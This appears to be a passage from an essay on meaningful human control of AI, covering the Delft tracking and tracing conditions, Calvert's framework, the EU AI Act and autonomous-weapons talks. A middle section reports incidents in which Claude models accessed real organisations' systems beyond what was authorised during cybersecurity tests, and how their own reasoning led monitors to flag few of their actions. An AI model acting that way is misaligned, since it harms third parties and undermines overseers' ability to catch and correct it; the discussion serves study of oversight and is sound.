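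Kozlovski (2025) gives grounds to expect disagreement even among careful teams. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, he argues that the relevant reasons, once weighed, do not always favour a single course of action. If one applicant has more experience and another learns faster, there may be no fact about who is better that the system could track. He also points out that tracing requires somebody to "understand" the system, but the theory doesn't specify whether this means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. The theory is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different settings.

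The designers reply that how much is enough depends on the context, and that people will have to learn it by building systems and evaluating them with those affected. This answer is reasonable for a design team, which mostly needs to know what to improve next, but it is much less useful to an inspector who must approve or reject the car. The group's claim that improving any one property leads to more meaningful control is also doubtful, because the properties can conflict. For example, a stronger override gives the driver more authority but also lets her take the car outside its moral domain.

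*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) proposes a weighted score with a numerical pass mark. The score measures how well a state can understand, predict and override a weapon, whether it has time to intervene, and how well it can audit the weapon's decisions. The ability to override counts for 30% of the total. A hypothetical well-governed system scores 0.91, which is below the pass mark of 0.98 for wholly civilian targets such as hospitals. Two teams using the same scores and weights would reach the same verdict, but they could still disagree about what the weights should be. A weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

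### Measurements in 2025 and 2026

Several of the paper's authors have since tried to measure the properties. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers from the Delft university community in a simulator. The car's speed was fixed, and the driver and software shared the steering. In each automated trial the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. In one mode, the driver and software both applied force to the wheel throughout. In the other, the software gave way whenever the driver steered firmly enough. After each trial the drivers rated statements based on the second, third and fourth properties. The researchers left out the first property, the moral domain, because it was the same in both modes.

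They had predicted fifteen links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings, and confirmed one. The more driver and software worked against each other at the wheel, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001). Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (p = 0.014). With fifteen independent tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce at least one significant result slightly more often than not. Only the first finding would survive a strict correction for this. The sample was small and uniform, so the other predicted links may still exist.

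A more basic weakness of the ratings as a test of the properties is that they measure how drivers felt. The software followed a fixed path and had no understanding of the driver, but steering that felt smoother could still make drivers feel understood. Drivers also felt responsible in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel that way, even where the system limited what they could do. A driver who feels responsible but has limited control satisfies the forward link of the fourth property, but may still be made a scapegoat, which the third property is meant to prevent.

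*CARE Drive* (2026) presents a method for measuring tracking in driving models that process images and language. The method checks whether the models' decisions respond systematically to explicit human reasons. Beyond cars, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the third property to support matching accountability to actual control over AI systems that write software. The paper also describes a 2025 study in which Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing criteria to interviews with 103 Tesla users. They found that the car's behavior did not always match drivers' expectations and that some drivers followed the required procedures inconsistently. Their method identifies failures but does not score compliance.

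### Calvert's principles and framework

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) addresses a different problem. People interpret the concept in so many ways that attempts to apply it are diverging. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts and derived nine principles, including tracking and tracing. Others include considering distant influences as well as the user, involving many stakeholders, evaluating systems after release and stating clearly how person and machine share control.

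Calvert's framework maps who can influence a system. The technology, its user and any remote supervisor are at the centre. Around them are designers, user training and the operating environment, and further out are government, regulators and society. The framework also includes ways to correct the system over time. After a crash, for example, public pressure might lead a regulator to demand attention monitoring, which the maker then installs through a software update. Calvert also adds redundancy, which he says the theory lacked, although the four-property paper does mention a fallback state. A remote supervisor could back up an inattentive driver, but one more person would then share the responsibility.

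Calvert counts the system's own learning as another way to improve control, and assumes that a car with AI will get better at following human reasons. But if the hiring software learned from each year's performance reviews, it might follow the managers' prejudices more and more closely.

Calvert sketches how a hospital might use the framework for AI diagnosis, but does not report a trial on a real system. The hospital would settle whether the physician, the supplier or the hospital itself is ultimately responsible, have a physician approve each diagnosis before treatment, and alert clinicians when the software's confidence is low. Doctors, patients' groups and regulators would then help to refine the arrangement. Calvert leaves the technical design needed for tracking outside his scope, so an engineer still has to work out how software could recognise a moral reason.

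### Too many meanings

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition. They draw on the philosopher Scott Robbins, who examined each word of the phrase. "Meaningful" can describe the control, or it can restrict which humans qualify, for example to trained radiologists when software reads X-rays. The human may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person the system makes decisions about. The control may be over the training data, the outputs or the decision to use AI.

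In the hiring case, one supplier could protect the manager's power to overrule a score, another the applicant's power to contest it, and a third the choice of training videos. All three could advertise meaningful human control, so a buyer would learn very little from the label. Robbins wants to keep the term, but he wants designers to work out which of its meanings apply to their system.

The existing lists differ in this way. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) draws five core elements for autonomous weapons from official statements and research published between 2013 and 2021. Calvert objects that Kwik's framework includes no person other than the operator. Calvert's preprint does not cite the four-property paper, although both come from Delft.

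Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues kept their properties open to suit many kinds of system. This does limited harm, because a team that applies the properties has to name particular people and say what each can do. Calvert's claim that the concept's breadth is a key strength, because it allows a comprehensive approach, is harder to accept. The engineer Mary Cummings has argued that people make mistakes with automated weapons, and that where machines do better, the authorities should certify the machines instead of relying on human control. Calvert answers that certification is itself part of meaningful human control, because the certifier is a human with a role in the system. But if the term covers both keeping an operator and replacing one with a certified machine, it cannot help an engineer choose between them.

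## Where the views part: alignment, human oversight and the law

Mary Cummings's proposal to certify machines that do better than people makes sense if the purpose of human control is safety, because a supervisor who makes outcomes worse then only weakens the system. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, control must also make it fair to hold somebody responsible, which a reliable machine does not do by itself. Jovana Davidovic argued in 2023 that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say what it is for, although its purpose should determine which institutions they build. Liu and Xu combine the two purposes. They want people to take part in an AI system's decisions and to be able to understand, interrupt and answer for them, and they expect this to keep the system aligned with human values.

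### Control for safety or for responsibility

Tracking is very similar to AI alignment. Alignment researchers want a system to behave well even in situations that nobody tested during development. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise ask how a system would behave if the facts or the commander's reasons changed. Both groups would worry about the program that recognised wolves by the snow. Sven Nyholm discussed value alignment together with responsibility gaps in a 2022 chapter.

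One difference is that alignment is usually a property of the AI model, while tracking is a property of the whole system of people, machines and surroundings. If a car handles cyclists badly, giving them a separate lane may be enough for tracking, but an alignment researcher would want to know what the car does when a cyclist enters its lane anyway.

Both approaches also have to settle whose reasons or values count. Shazeda Ahmed raised this question about alignment at Delft in October 2025, in a talk called "The Social Life of 'AI Alignment'", which was part of a different series from the Agora. TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) describes two unfinished papers that study alignment research as a social activity. For one, Ahmed and her co-authors interviewed alignment researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits about their daily work and its difficulties. The other, led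 by Abeba Birhane, examines what, if anything definite, leading alignment papers mean by "human values", and how their authors put those values into practice and evaluate the result.

The abstract is sceptical in tone but gives no findings. Ahmed presents AI safety as a response to two opposite stories about the future, one utopian and one catastrophic, and connects alignment to alliances between governments and technology firms against regulation. Her question about values applies equally to tracking, since somebody has to judge which reasons are "relevant".

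Unlike alignment, the tracing condition requires someone who both understands the system and accepts that others may blame them for its effects. Suppose a hospital's software orders the waiting list exactly as its doctors would after careful thought, even in cases they have never met. The doctors have stopped checking it, the engineers who understood it have left the supplier, and the hospital's board assumes that the supplier is answerable. The software is aligned and passes the tracking condition, but it fails the tracing condition because there is no such person. Training the software further would not help, since the fault lies in how the hospital and the supplier are organised.

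The hospital has lost the people who would notice if the list became wrong, and a patient who wants to know why she must wait has nobody to ask. Someone who cares only about safety may question whether this matters as long as the list stays correct. Those who worry about control gaps, as Hindriks and Veluwenkamp do, will find the loss of expertise more serious. Having nobody to ask may matter more to the patient.

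### Claude models in real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, built by the same outside partner, in which the models had to find information hidden in a fictional network. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic analyses them as alignment failures, so applying the Delft conditions to them is an interpretation, not Anthropic's finding.

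Anthropic's researchers ran a test very like Nozick's. They restarted models from points within the original runs and changed the evidence to see whether the actions changed too. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Its behaviour resembles that of Fischer and Ravizza's agoraphobic, who accepts that she ought to go out but stays inside.

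The model had access to the evidence. When the researchers showed individual outputs from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to classify the outputs as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls the original model's handling of the evidence "biased reasoning" and its persistence "recklessness".

Claude Opus 4.7 did better on one point. Its written reasoning recognised that the target was a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise. The model almost never checked whether it had permission, but it went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

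One good outcome is weak evidence of tracking, just as the wolf program's perfect score was. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as its reasoning identified the target as real, but when the researchers reran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases.

The models also followed some human reasons at the expense of others. The testers wanted them to find the hidden information and presumably also to leave outsiders alone, but the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale, the first reason is proximal and the second is distal. Their rule is that the distal reason should take priority, which is the right answer here, but the models responded to the proximal reason and neglected the distal one.

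In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the company found the fourth incident, Anthropic judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. By September it had changed its view, concluding that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. On the Delft account, tracking failed either way, because the network, the instructions and the model all belong to one system. The closed network was meant to serve the same purpose as the separate traffic lane. This wider view makes it harder to blame only the network or only the model, but an engineer still needs Anthropic's distinction between operational and alignment failures to know what to repair.

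Tracing is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that neither it nor its partner, Irregular, knew about the open connection, which it attributes to a misunderstanding between them. It also lists precautions that could have exposed the error, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs as they happened. People in both organisations were therefore in a position to understand the danger, and the 2018 account requires no more knowledge than that. The published reports do not establish whether any one of these people had also accepted that others might blame them for the result.

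Anthropic approached the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with what it calls a blameless review. Such reviews are good for safety because engineers report mistakes more readily when they do not fear punishment. But the reviews deliberately leave aside the question of who is to blame, which tracing is meant to answer. A company that accepts responsibility also does not meet the tracing condition unless a suitably placed person inside it accepts responsibility too.

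Anthropic's choice between two trained versions of Mythos 5 is easier to trace. One was trained on exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking users needless questions. Anthropic released the second version. It scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

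Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and gave it more such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model 4.1. The people who chose the released version knew that alignment was at stake, as the forward link in the designers' fourth property requires, but they had poor evidence about how much. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff, and may be able to reconstruct more of the chain.

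Newer models do better on alignment. In a simulated repetition of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A later model might bring the figure to zero, but two organisations could still misunderstand each other about who checks the network.

### Whether a supervisor can have real control

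Governments often respond to risks like these by requiring a person to oversee the system. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). According to Tom Crick's summary of the review in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the policies often assume that people can do supervisory work which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. Such a policy can do harm, because a supervisor's presence may reassure the public about a flawed algorithm. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department, but writes in a personal capacity.

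Later evidence fits Green's conclusion. Drivers in George and colleagues' simulator, for example, felt responsible despite having limited control. During the Claude incidents, there was no human input between a model's reasoning and its actions. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. When Anthropic reported the other three in July, the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

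There is too much material for direct supervision to work. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. A person who spent one minute on each, without a break, would need more than 900 years. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. At this scale, people supervise AI through other AI, and their control depends on how good that AI is.

Anthropic tested this by running several monitoring systems on the records of the first three incidents. One monitor, which examines records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

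A second system, which checks each action before a model carries it out, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise. Its newest monitors, built to detect models that leave their test environment, caught the behaviour reliably.

These are tests of software on three incidents, so they do not measure how well people supervise. But they suggest a risk that human reviewers will also find a system's account of itself persuasive. Tsiakas recommended explainable AI to his Agora audience as a way to keep people involved, but an explanation from a system that has gone wrong can make the error harder to see. A reviewer might do better to judge the system's actions before reading its explanation.

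Reviewers can also hand their own work to a machine. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) mentions a news report that several contractors who graded the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

All this counts against last-minute supervision more than against human control in general. The people who decided how to train Mythos 5 had time to think, and those who set up the test network could have checked it before anything started. Crick similarly treats control as depending on the whole organisation. An override button is of little use if the supervisor lacks information or time, or if the employer discourages pressing it. The Delft designers made a similar point when they tied responsibility to authority and ability.

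### What lawmakers ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include hiring software. Under Article 14, as Crick describes it, supervisors must be aware of a system's limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard the output, override it or stop the system. The article's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it is mainly about safety. It uses neither the phrase "meaningful human control" nor the Delft conditions.

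Article 14 requires much more than a person's presence, but a supervisor who knows about automation bias may still suffer from it. McClune complains that nobody specifies who the supervisor is or how a company should comply. She gives December 2027 as the deadline for most global companies, sixteen months later than the August 2026 date that the act, as passed in 2024, set for most high-risk systems. There is therefore little experience of how the duty works.

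In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the weakness in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. Crick quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view, rather than one shaped by the system's output. Anthropic's monitor lacked that independence because of Mythos 5's reasoning.

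Crick adds that reviewers need the power to act on their view in the time available. He also wants people affected by a decision to know that AI was involved, to receive reasons and to have an effective way to challenge the result. This would help the rejected job applicant in AiTech's example. In the sentence Crick quotes, the committee objects to token supervision, as the Delft philosophers do, but does not use their conditions of tracking and tracing. Crick introduces those himself, citing Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

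The committee's other recommendations have more to do with safety. They include prior approval for high-risk systems and a ban on very powerful ones that risk widespread and serious harm, for instance because they could evade human control. None of this is law yet.

The diplomats in Geneva have been discussing control over weapons since before the Delft account existed. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered three days before the group adopted its report, describes what the draft then required under human control and judgement:

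- a responsible chain of command
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate the weapon

Several of the statement's items resemble the Delft designers' properties, though the statement does not cite Delft. The limits on time and place would form part of a moral operational design domain. The chain of command helps with tracing but would not meet the tracing condition on its own.

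The wording may also have weakened. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach the word "human" to both "control" and "judgment". In the automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair refers to "control and human judgment", which seems to attach "human" only to "judgment". Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

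On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the weapons convention gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Brazil's ambassador said that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus.

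Three days earlier, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. This is the older diplomatic use of the phrase, which does not depend on tracking and tracing. Liu and Xu observed in 2025 that the concept was not yet part of international humanitarian law and that the United States criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. The November decision leaves the experts to work out what control should mean in a legal text.

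States will find it hard to agree on human control of weapons. In the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate accepts that human control helps weapons comply with the laws of war, but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods. Austria wants common rules because it fears that states will interpret human control in many different ways. Under Russia's approach, a state could decide that a soldier who presses a button when a computer signals has enough control.
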